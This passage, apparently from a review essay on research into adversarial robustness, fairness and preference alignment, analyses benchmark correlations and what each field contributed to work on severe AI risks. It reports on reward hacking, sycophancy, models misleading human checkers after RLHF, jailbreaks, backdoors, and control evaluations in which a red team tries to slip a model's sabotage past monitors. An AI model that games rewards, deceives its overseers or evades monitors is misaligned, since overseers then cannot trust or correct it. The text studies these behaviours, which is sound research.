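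In 2025 and 2026 academic attention moved towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code on tests. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13,388 papers popular on the AI platform Hugging Face. RLHF appeared in about 25 per cent of the papers on reinforcement learning in mid-2024. By early 2025, about 65 per cent mentioned GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no critic. That figure somewhat overstates the change, because GRPO also works with a reward model fitted to preferences, and popular papers are only 2 to 3 per cent of the preprints on the main repository. Other counts show a shift in the same direction. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026)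 found that papers with the keyword "reasoning" at five leading conferences rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted 1,098 preprints that made substantial use of mathematics benchmarks in 2024, and 1,366 in the first half of 2025. The papers covered in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) include 8 from 2024 and 109 from 2025. A program that checks answers does not favour long ones, but it can only be used where somebody can specify a correct answer in advance, which excludes most questions about what an operator intends.

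Preference training remains in use. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes DPO as a standard alternative to RLHF for open models, and Raheja and Pochhi wrote their synthesis partly to help developers choose among the many variants.

### What preference training achieved

The best argument for the boom is that the method helped with problems people had with language models. Before it, a user who typed a question into GPT-3 might get a list of further questions, since that is a plausible way for the text to continue. InstructGPT followed instructions more reliably. On tasks where it should have relied on a supplied text, it made up information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language.

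Preference training also taught models to refuse some harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. OpenAI had combined RLHF with extra rewards from a classifier that checked for proper refusals, so human preferences account for only part of the reduction. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) reduced the need for human labels on harmful material. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI judge then uses such principles to compare answers. The developers can read and debate these principles more easily than the unstated preferences of contractors.

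These are real reductions in harm, and the adversarial examples boom produced nothing comparable in products that people use. They are also mostly improvements in how a model responds to ordinary requests. Following instructions better also makes a model a better product, and win rates rise with general ability, so it is difficult to separate the safety gain from other improvements.

### A precise loss and a changeable judge

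The training objective is as formal as the min–max problem for adversarial examples. Groups that use the same comparisons, starting model and β are solving the same problem, and many variants differ from DPO in only one function. But the preference itself has no formal definition, and an answer that wins with one judge can lose with another. Results on CIFAR-10 don't depend on a judge, because an attack either changes the model's label for an image or does not.

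Preference alignment has plenty of shared data and several public leaderboards, but scores from different years are hard to compare because AlpacaEval changed both its judge and its baseline between versions, and visitors to Chatbot Arena ask different questions every month. In adversarial robustness, by contrast, RobustBench has kept the same test since 2020.

Evaluation is very cheap when a model does the judging. Training a competitive CIFAR-10 defence takes an enormous amount of computation, although scoring its robustness takes little. By contrast, a university group with a few good graphics cards can train and test a new DPO variant in about a day. Careful human evaluation still costs as much as it did for InstructGPT, so researchers are tempted, as in fairness, to rely on the convenient test.

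A model can achieve a higher win rate without addressing the original safety concern, most often by giving longer answers. Researchers can also set that concern aside openly. The title of the Zephyr paper describes a method for the "distillation" of alignment, and the model's MT-Bench score was a record for its size. In the introduction, Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they were concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether the model produces harmful outputs or gives illegal advice.

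## Whether higher scores meant safer systems

Higher robustness and fairness scores, like higher win rates, may only reflect a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly scores on dozens of safety benchmarks, including some from all three areas, correlate with general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary progress in ability as progress in safety.

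### The capabilities correlation

The study first gives each model a single score for general ability. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, took 26 chat models that anyone can download and collected their results on twelve ability benchmarks. These cover school mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and similar subjects. The results form a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and the team rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds twelve weights w, whose squares add up to 1, that make the weighted totals differ as much as possible from model to model. The weighted total for model i is its capabilities score:

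$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

This one number accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the table, because models that do well on one ability benchmark usually do well on the rest. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarising the study, a co-author suspects that a plain average would have given similar results.

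The team then ranked the models twice, by capabilities score and by safety score, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and opposite ones −100 per cent. Suppose there are five models, and the most able one comes last for safety while the others each move up a place. The squared differences are 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 20, and the correlation is 0.

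Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation. They reversed some scores so that a higher score always means a safer model. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level is about as closely tied to general ability as another ability benchmark would be. They treat anything below 40 per cent as low. For image classifiers, they used separate sets of models and measured ability by accuracy on ImageNet.

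| Boom | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | ImageNet-A | Correct labels for unaltered but difficult photographs | 97.9 |
| Adversarial examples | Projected gradient descent on ImageNet | Correct labels under attack with the 8/255 budget | −41.8 |
| Fairness | BBQ Ambiguous | Declining to guess when a text does not give the answer | −37.3 |
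| Fairness | CrowS-Pairs | Showing no preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5 |
| Fairness | Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions about people of different groups | 33.2 |
| Fairness | BBQ Disambiguated | Correct answers when the text does give them | 76.8 |
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench | High marks from GPT-4 | 78.7 |
| Preference alignment | Chatbot Arena | Votes from visitors | 62.1 |

Scores on the preference benchmarks behave like scores on ability tests. They also rise with training compute, with correlations of 79.8 per cent for MT-Bench and 61.5 per cent for Chatbot Arena. The two halves of BBQ, a bias benchmark, give very different results. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions to check whether a model can answer questions at all, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety measure.

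### Static and dynamic attacks

Robustness benchmarks for language models split in the same way as those for images. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool the models of the time, had a capabilities correlation of 81.5 per cent. Standard language questions had a correlation of 61.7 per cent without any attack. The figure was 65.5 per cent for AdvGLUE, which adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to such questions, and 45.8 per cent for AdvGLUE++, a later version with stronger attacks. The attacks therefore did little to separate robustness from ability. Three collections of jailbreaks had negative correlations: −31.4 per cent for prompts written by people, −42.8 per cent for prompts refined by another language model, and −28.4 per cent for strings of characters found with gradients.

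Ren and colleagues suggest that ordinary progress raises scores on static tests more easily than on dynamic attacks. This fits the image benchmarks, since ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photographs and projected gradient descent computes a new attack for each classifier. It fits the jailbreaks less well, because these were transfer attacks, which researchers prepare in advance and reuse on other models. How the tests define success may explain more. Models score well on ANLI, AdvGLUE and ImageNet-A by answering hard questions correctly, much as they do on an ability benchmark, but they score well on the jailbreak tests by not doing what the prompt requests.

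The correlation of −41.8 per cent for image classifiers probably reflects the choice of models. Of the 64 classifiers listed for this test, 52 are versions of four network designs, nearly all trained against attacks of different strengths. Training against a stronger attack tends to make a network more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, so a set like this tends to produce a negative correlation. The result is not evidence that more capable classifiers are more fragile. The record holders on CIFAR-10, for example, improved on both attacked and unaltered images between 2018 and 2024.

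### Reading a high or a low correlation

The MT-Bench result means that developers could raise the score by building more able models. What the benchmark measures may still be worth having, because a chatbot has to understand a request before it can do what the user intends. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a benchmark captures a safety property and its scores also rise with ability, the property will probably improve anyway, and safety researchers should work on something else.

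A higher score indicates a safer system only if the benchmark captures the relevant safety property. The summary post concedes that a benchmark highly correlated with ability may not capture it, and may miss ways in which safety and ability could diverge. That is the more worrying possibility for preference alignment, since votes reveal little about the hard-to-evaluate tasks that concerned Leike and colleagues in 2018.

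A reader of the post objected that more able models also tend to be newer, and so may have had more safety training. The correlation would then partly reflect past safety work. A co-author agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models and ability benchmarks the researchers choose. The study's MT-Bench results partly answer the objection, because the correlation was still 64.2 per cent among 27 base models, which had no preference training. Some of the best base models scored higher than many chat models.

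Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, meaning abstract arguments about which research will make AI safe, a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Their evidence is that such arguments predicted the correlations badly. But if current benchmarks miss a concern, that is a reason to doubt the benchmarks, and the concern may still be sound. One result fits the theorists' expectation that some failings will persist as models become more able. Sycophancy, or repeating the user's preferred answer, was worse in more able models, with a correlation of −66.8 per cent. Preference training is unlikely to be the whole cause, since the figure for base models was almost the same.

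Low correlations are harder to interpret, because a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have one. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their low figures for bias do not validate the datasets. With 26 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings will be above 39 per cent or below −39 per cent about one time in twenty, so chance alone could explain all three bias figures. Eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, which makes the effective sample smaller. Two of the results also change sign between chat and base models. BBQ Ambiguous goes from −37.3 to 30.8 per cent, and CrowS-Pairs from 28.5 to −31.6 per cent.

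If these benchmarks all measured bias, a model that did well on one should usually do well on the others. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the study's data to compare the low-correlation benchmarks with one another, including the three for bias. Many were barely correlated, and only the three jailbreak tests showed clear agreement.

The study's bias benchmarks also apply only to language models. It did not test equalised odds or predictive parity, or any classifier trained on COMPAS, so it has little bearing on the earlier part of the fairness boom.

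### Comparing a model with itself

Papers on DPO and its variants often train the same starting model in several ways and compare the results. Differences in model size therefore cannot explain a higher win rate, and a correlation across 26 different models is weak evidence about such comparisons.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the true answers. It adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If two calibration methods leave a model's accuracy unchanged, researchers can use the Brier score to tell which method is better. Across chat models, though, the score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure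 of calibration error alone.

Comparing different models can give the opposite result to comparing the same model before and after preference training. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the capabilities correlation was 81.2 per cent, so more able chat models usually did better. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested four small models before and after preference training on a public dataset from Anthropic. After training, the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA was lower by an average of 25 per cent. The models became better at recognising immoral acts, missing about 39 per cent of them instead of 57 per cent, but their agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent. Most of the loss of truthfulness and the increase in bias came from the first stage, in which the models learned to imitate the preferred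 answers. The largest model had only about 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

Style can also raise a model's win rate when the model's size stays the same. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the answers of a small Llama 3 model before an automatic judge compared them with GPT-4's. Changing an important fact in each answer reduced the model's score by 13 per cent. Shortening the answers reduced it by 63 per cent, and making them sarcastic reduced it by 96 per cent. When the judge also rated style, correctness and safety separately, the ranking by style matched the overall ranking exactly.

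Feuer and colleagues also compared eight leading models' scores on this benchmark, Arena-Hard, with their scores on two large collections of questions with known answers. The correlations were only 40 and 51 per cent, compared with 65 and 68 per cent for Chatbot Arena. Some win rates may therefore depend less on ability than the MT-Bench result suggests, but much of what ability doesn't explain appears to reflect style rather than safety.

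### Newer models

The language models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations describe that period. The main analysis also leaves out closed models such as GPT-4o, which scored well above all the open ones. Later studies have repeated parts of the analysis, but the two largest, both from 2026, did not cover win rates or image classifiers.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, averaged over its two halves, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. This held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Developers continued to rely on BBQ accuracy. OpenAI reported it for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic reported it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and neither company reported results from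 any other bias benchmark for those models.

Another of their benchmarks uses the income-prediction task from the Adult dataset and scores models by demographic parity. Models with more knowledge tended to score worse. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned how income differs between groups and reproduced those differences in their predictions. As models become more capable, they can therefore improve on one bias benchmark and get worse on another.

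The results for jailbreaks may have changed since 2024. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 8 per cent between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks across 21 models, and 34 per cent across an expanded set of 41. The correlations in the older study were negative. Developers may have added more safety training to their most able models, as the reader's objection would predict, but the two studies also used different prompts and measures of ability. Small samples are another reason for caution. Two of the safety benchmarks in the 2026 paper had a correlation of −64 per cent across seven models, but 2 per cent across 18.

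*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy, as Ren and colleagues had recommended. It defines honesty as not stating what the model believes to be false when pressured to do so. Across 27 models, the correlation with training computation was 87.3 per cent for accuracy and −59.9 per cent for honesty. A benchmark that rewarded only correct answers would not have shown that honesty tended to fall as training computation rose.

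### The easiest scores to raise

Of the three fields, preference alignment had the scores that were easiest to raise without addressing the original safety concern. Companies were already building larger models and training them on more data, and results for base models suggest that this was enough to improve MT-Bench scores without any preference training. Developers could raise scores further by making answers longer or more polished.

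Robust accuracy under the standard attack is at the other extreme. An undefended classifier scores close to zero, so a high score requires deliberate work on robustness, even if that work doesn't address the security concern.

For fairness, the answer depends on the benchmark. A more capable language model will usually do better on BBQ Disambiguated, but it may do worse on demographic parity. With older classifiers, developers usually had to target the chosen fairness criterion directly.

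## What each boom contributed to research on severe risks

Even when a score stops reflecting the concern that motivated it, the people, methods and ideas behind it can still be useful to others. Researchers who study severe risks have drawn on all three booms, but they used only a small part of each literature, and some of the people involved in a boom had worried about severe risks before it began.

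### Four channels

One field can contribute researchers, methods, ideas, institutions or funding to another. Each leaves its own evidence. Researchers usually announce job changes, funders publish their grants, and people who reuse a method or an idea normally cite its origin.

Without evidence of influence, two fields may merely resemble each other, often because both borrowed from a third. Long before anyone attacked a neural network, security engineers assumed that attackers know how a system works, and Goodhart's law comes from economics. Sorting papers by topic does not separate influence from resemblance. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) classed both adversarial robustness and fairness as technical AI safety, but this does not show whether anyone working on severe risks used the papers.

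### Learned rewards as targets

The first contribution of adversarial examples to research on severe risks was the idea that an AI system could exploit errors in a learned reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems about accidents, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. This is reward hacking, and the paper gives six possible causes. One is that a reward for something as abstract as a clean office may have to come from a neural network, which adversarial examples can fool. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training, which would be only a partial remedy because such errors are one form of reward hacking among several.

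A little algebra shows why a system might exploit these errors without any attacker. Suppose the learned reward for an answer y is the true reward plus an error:

$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) + e(y)$$

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its real quality, r, and an error, e. An attacker searches for answers with a large e. Training favors answers with a high score, and error raises the score as much as real quality does. If r and e are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the average is error, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average.

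Some alignment researchers think the analogy with adversarial examples adds little. They argue that nobody is choosing inputs to defeat the reward, and that models make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs anyway. The algebra supports their first point because it doesn't require an attacker. But it also shows that training favours the mistakes that raise the score.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) linked adversarial examples to alignment more explicitly. It said that a system told to maximise a learned reward has an incentive to find errors in that reward, so researchers should make learned rewards robust and regularly test them for loopholes. Nicholas Carlini, who had spent years breaking defences against adversarial images, was now applying the idea to alignment himself. The paper also advised robustness researchers not to focus too heavily on attacks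 that make only small changes to an input, and suggested studying attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender does not know about in advance.

The link to later experiments is weaker. The 2022 study of over-optimised reward models drew mainly on Goodhart's law and used ordinary optimisation rather than attacks. Its finding that true quality first rises and then falls looks like an application of this idea, and John Schulman co-wrote the study and both of the papers above. But most of the similarity in content could have arisen without any research on altered images.

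### Birds and bicycles

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues tried to move the field towards worst-case safety by proposing a contest with a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker wins by finding any picture that every human judge recognises as one of the two but the classifier confidently labels as the other. The picture need not resemble an existing one, so the attacker is not limited by a perturbation budget ε.

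The defender had to publish the code and the trained model. To prevent classifiers from abstaining on everything, the organisers required correct answers on 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures. Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days without a single confident mistake.

These contest rules answered much of the criticism that the field was studying a toy game, but they made attacks harder to evaluate. With no limit on how much an attacker may change a picture, people have to judge every attacked picture, so the organisers planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team. RobustBench, which needs no human judges, became the field's standard instead.

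Several people who co-wrote the contest paper later worked on advanced AI and its risks. Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic, and Catherine Olsson and Carlini later joined the company. Paul Christiano, another co-author, had already helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, so robustness research did not draw him to the subject.

### Robustness grants

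Funders worried about advanced AI also paid for academic robustness research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Madry's work at MIT on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It also recommended $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington and supported Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford with $330,792. All three co-wrote the 2017 paper that established adversarial training with projected gradient descent.

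Open Philanthropy also recommended $330,000 each for Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Dawn Song at Berkeley. Two younger researchers received repeated support. Open Philanthropy recommended $87,829 for Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral work at Berkeley, and Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University* records another $343,235 in July 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 for Cihang Xie at UC Santa Cruz, and Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz* records another $114,000 in January 2023, partly to pay two graduate students.

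These nine grants total about $3.96 million for seven researchers, all under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Olsson, the contest author, investigated several of them for the funder. The money also supported work beyond the small-change problem. In a much smaller agreement, Open Philanthropy reimbursed four researchers $2,351 for technology costs in a study of attacks that a defender does not foresee.

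A grant that funded a boom is good evidence of the funder's motive, but it doesn't show what the boom produced. A boom counts as having contributed to research on severe risks only if its work or its people later became part of that research.

### Robustness researchers in safety posts

In October 2023 OpenAI put Aleksander Mądry in charge of Preparedness, a new team meant to forecast and protect against catastrophic risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves without human control. That December he addressed a US Senate forum, focusing on catastrophic risk (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*). OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024.

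In August 2024, OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board and its safety committee, citing his work on the robustness of classifiers among his qualifications (OpenAI, 2024). He now chairs the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's committee overseeing safety and security across OpenAI. The foundation later added Christiano to the same committee, as Axios reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*). One of the more important safety bodies in the industry therefore includes a robustness researcher and a pioneer of preference learning.

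Carlini's case shows why a change of employer is weaker evidence than a change of subject. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic to continue his research on adversarial machine learning. He wanted to influence the design of leading models before their release, and he objected to DeepMind's restrictions on publishing. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he allowed for wide uncertainty. His mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, now lists control, scheming and deception among his interests (MATS, *Nicholas Carlini*). His subject seems to have widened, but his own account does not support the idea that adversarial examples led him to worry about losing control of AI.

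None of these careers shows that a grant caused the later move. Madry and Kolter were already leading figures in machine learning, which could explain both the grants and the appointments.

### The injury filter

Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment group, adopted adversarial training to show that a system could avoid one kind of failure almost without exception. This was practice for powerful systems that might cause a catastrophe by failing once. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless test task in which a language model continued stories and a second model, the filter, had to block every continuation where somebody got hurt.

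Contractors tried to write passages describing injuries that the filter would miss, using software that suggested wording changes, and the team trained the filter on the results. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reported that contractors using the software took an average of 26 minutes to fool the trained filter, up from 13 minutes before the training. The filter had improved but was still well short of near-perfect reliability.

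Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), soon said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the group's first announcement had been too positive and that the project had produced much less progress on alignment than they had hoped. The filter still let through injuries in randomly sampled stories, and adversarial training had not reduced how often this happened. After about 40 minutes with the software, a colleague produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The filter gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of describing an injury.

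Critics who knew the robustness literature thought Redwood should have expected this. Hundreds of researchers had tried to build similar defences for almost a decade, and even the best classifiers on ImageNet still failed on more than half of the images when attacked with barely visible changes. Some critics also pointed to a closer precedent in language research, where groups at Meta and elsewhere had been training models on examples that people wrote to fool them. They asked whether Meta's work was alignment research too if Redwood's was, even though the people doing it had no particular interest in catastrophe. It could well be, if research is classified by its use rather than its motive.

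Supporters replied that Redwood had a different aim. It set no limit on how far an attacker could change a passage, and it initially cared only about failures in which the model understood that a passage described an injury but let it through anyway. Eliminating those failures might have been possible even if perfect classification was not, but the team found it hard to keep them separate from other failures.

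The critics were right about the outcome, but their explanation only partly fits the details. Image defences usually learned to resist familiar attacks but failed against new ones, whereas Redwood's filter had barely learned to resist even the familiar ones. At an even threshold, it classified more than 99 per cent of the held-out passages written with the software as harmless, although 79 per cent of the comparable training passages had been labelled injurious. The models were small and trained on only about 6,000 adversarial examples, and the team updated the filter just once while collecting examples with the final version of the software. A larger model and more rounds might have given a clearer test of adversarial training.

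The project's most useful result may have been a lesson about choosing tasks. A filter will miss an injury if it doesn't understand the phrase describing it, and a more capable model would fix this without teaching anyone about alignment. Ziegler's team worried more about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system that hacks the data centre it runs in and feeds its operators false information. He therefore recommended tasks that a model can fail badly only if it is competent. Although the project was unsuccessful, this argument influenced what a major funder wanted to pay for. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a 2025 guide for grant applicants, recommends the argument by name and prefers research on competent violations to research on mere mistakes.

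### Reusing the attacker

The min–max formula also found a new use inside language models. Nobody can search every possible prompt for the one that triggers bad behaviour, so some researchers change the model's activations instead, which are the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. In latent adversarial training, h turns the prompt x into activations, g turns these into an answer, and y is the desired behaviour:

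$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

This method uses the image formula but applies the change δ to the activations instead of the pixels, still with a limit on its size. Open Philanthropy recommended $45,000 for a project led by Stephen Casper on the method. Its 2025 guide lists the method as a promising alternative to ordinary adversarial training, which works poorly on unfamiliar attacks and makes language models less capable. The guide also describes a familiar limitation, that a rare prompt that causes terrible behaviour may produce activations far from any known ones, so a search within the size limit would miss it.

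Robustness researchers also learned, after many failures, to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Open Philanthropy made similar demands of applicants. Researchers who study backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, must assume the attacker can change the model's weights at will. Those who try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have to show that someone with access to the weights cannot recover it.

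Control evaluations apply the same habit to a model that may be working against its developers. A blue team designs a way to use the model safely, for example by having another model check its output. A red team then decides how the untrusted model behaves and tries to get sabotage past the checks. The blue team's task is easier than defending against jailbreaks, because it only has to catch the model before it does serious harm.

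The funder grouped all of this under adversarial machine learning, which is evidence that the work is related. The principle came from computer security, but the adversarial examples boom contributed many public cases of defences that looked sound until someone tested them properly, and a generation of researchers who knew how to test them.

### Recruits and posters

Some alignment researchers credit adversarial examples with getting machine learning researchers to take alignment seriously. The effect was easy to demonstrate and hard to explain away, and people who disliked speculation about superintelligence could study this failure on their own computers. Others remember conference halls full of posters on slightly different attacks and defences within the ε budget, and say that nearly all the posters wrongly claimed to help AI safety, alignment or robustness.

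Both claims can be true, because the first is about people and the second is about papers. But the evidence for recruitment is mostly about well-known individuals, some of whom were already interested in severe risks. Nobody has shown how many of the thousands of authors in the boom moved to severe risks, or how many would have done so anyway. The complaint about posters has better support, because independent tests broke so many of the defences. It goes too far only if it implies that none of the work was worth keeping, since latent adversarial training uses the much-mocked ε budget almost unchanged.

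### What fairness lent

Fairness research contributed more to how companies report on their models than to how they align them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with every trained model, stating its intended uses and reporting its performance separately for different groups of people, including combinations such as older women. OpenAI credited the proposal as the inspiration for its GPT-2 model card, and in 2023 it again credited earlier work on model cards in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card.

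OpenAI's card for GPT-4 covers stereotypes and unequal quality of service, but also help with weapons and the possibility that a model might seek power. By then, reports on severe risks used a format that fairness researchers had designed. The people who extended it to those risks were mainly company staff. Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the proposal, did not move into catastrophic-risk research and became prominent critics of it.

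Bias tests were also taken up in research on severe risks, and in one case a researcher moved into that field too. Samuel Bowman of New York University co-wrote CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, then joined Anthropic and worked on alignment. He came from language processing more broadly, so he is only a partial example of a fairness researcher who changed subject.

The origin of third-party audits is harder to trace. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Five years later, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. Both were outside tests of a company's product, but the first probably did not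 influence the second. When fairness researchers at Google designed an auditing procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), they drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance. Researchers on severe risks could have borrowed from the same industries.

The two kinds of audit also differ in whether they need the company's permission. Buolamwini and Gebru could test the products without it because anyone could use them. The Alignment Research Center needed early access from OpenAI, which gave the company some influence over what outsiders could examine.

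Some critics object that risk-focused work adopted the formats of fairness research but neglected fairness itself. Recent model reports partly support this objection. The original model card was built around comparisons between groups, while OpenAI and Anthropic have reported only one bias benchmark, BBQ, for some of their newer models. But formats are useful partly because researchers can adapt them to other kinds of harm, and developers had good reasons to add tests for weapons and sabotage. The objection is strongest where these tests replaced fairness tests rather than supplementing them.

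### The wrong yardstick?

Many fairness researchers would reject the question of what their field did for research on catastrophic risk. In March 2023, Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors replied to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that talk of a future apocalypse distracts from harms that companies are causing now, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. On this view, treating fairness research as a preliminary to something more important repeats the mistake of putting imagined victims ahead of real ones.

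Raji and Dobbe make a less hostile version of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They examine real incidents and conclude that the vocabulary of the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues describes only part of what goes wrong, because institutions and the people who use a system also cause failures. This raises the reverse question of what safety researchers should have learned from fairness research. Amodei and colleagues had listed fairness among the related topics they set aside, though they expected a fruitful overlap. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned it chiefly as one of the values that a machine might learn.

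The objection is right about how to judge fairness research as a whole. A method that keeps one person from being wrongly detained has succeeded, whether or not it helps control advanced AI. But people who work on severe risks still need to know which tools they can borrow, so it still matters what fairness research contributed to their work. If it contributed little, that is not a criticism of the field, which had a different aim.

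### Preferences and their failures

Work on preference alignment began with a concern about severe risks. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight, the problem of training a system when people can judge only a little of what it does. They suggested predicting the reward from a few human evaluations and proposed video games as a test. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and others did much the same, using human choices between clips. The idea therefore predates the boom after 2022, but the boom gave researchers many trained models in which to study its failures.

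The best-known studies of those failures came from companies. OpenAI's staff measured reward over-optimisation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five chatbots tended to flatter users by agreeing with their views. Part of the explanation was the training data, in which people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

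Humans may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by having a weak model label data for a strong one. GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks when trained with a modified loss on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It did better than the weaker model, but not as well as when trained on correct labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task on which preference alignment depends.

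University researchers contributed too, mostly later. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a team from several universities and Anthropic, asked people to check a model's answers under time pressure. After preference training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems. This is direct evidence for the old worry that a judge's approval can rise without the work getting better.

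The academic studies of length rewards and of DPO's effect on refusals are also useful to risk-focused researchers, because they show how training methods go wrong. But they are a small part of the literature, and most papers propose new loss functions and report higher win rates. There is also less evidence that this boom drew researchers into work on severe risks than there is for adversarial examples, since many central figures, including Christiano and Jan Leike, were already working on alignment before it began.

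### The booms by channel

| Channel | Adversarial examples | Fairness | Preference alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Madry and Kolter took senior safety posts; Carlini's subject widened | Few clear cases; Bowman is a partial one | Mostly people already concerned about severe risks |
| Methods | Adversarial training, later applied to activations; tests by fully informed attackers | Model cards and bias tests | Reward models and preference training, as tools and as objects of study |
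| Ideas | Learned rewards as something a system can exploit | Harm depends on institutions as well as models, though risk researchers made less use of this | Evidence on over-optimisation, flattery and weak supervision |
| Institutions and funding | About $4 million in grants to universities | Reporting practices inside companies; audits are a doubtful case | Safety teams at companies, most of them older than the academic boom |

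Preference alignment is the closest of the three to research on severe risks in subject, but much of its contribution came from company teams that would probably have done the work without thousands of academic papers. Research on adversarial examples provides the clearest cases of academic work changing what risk-focused researchers did, mainly through its attack methods and its record of failure. Fairness research made a narrower contribution, but one that has spread widely, since the leading companies now publish a model card or system card with each major release.

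## What paper counts and co-authorship show

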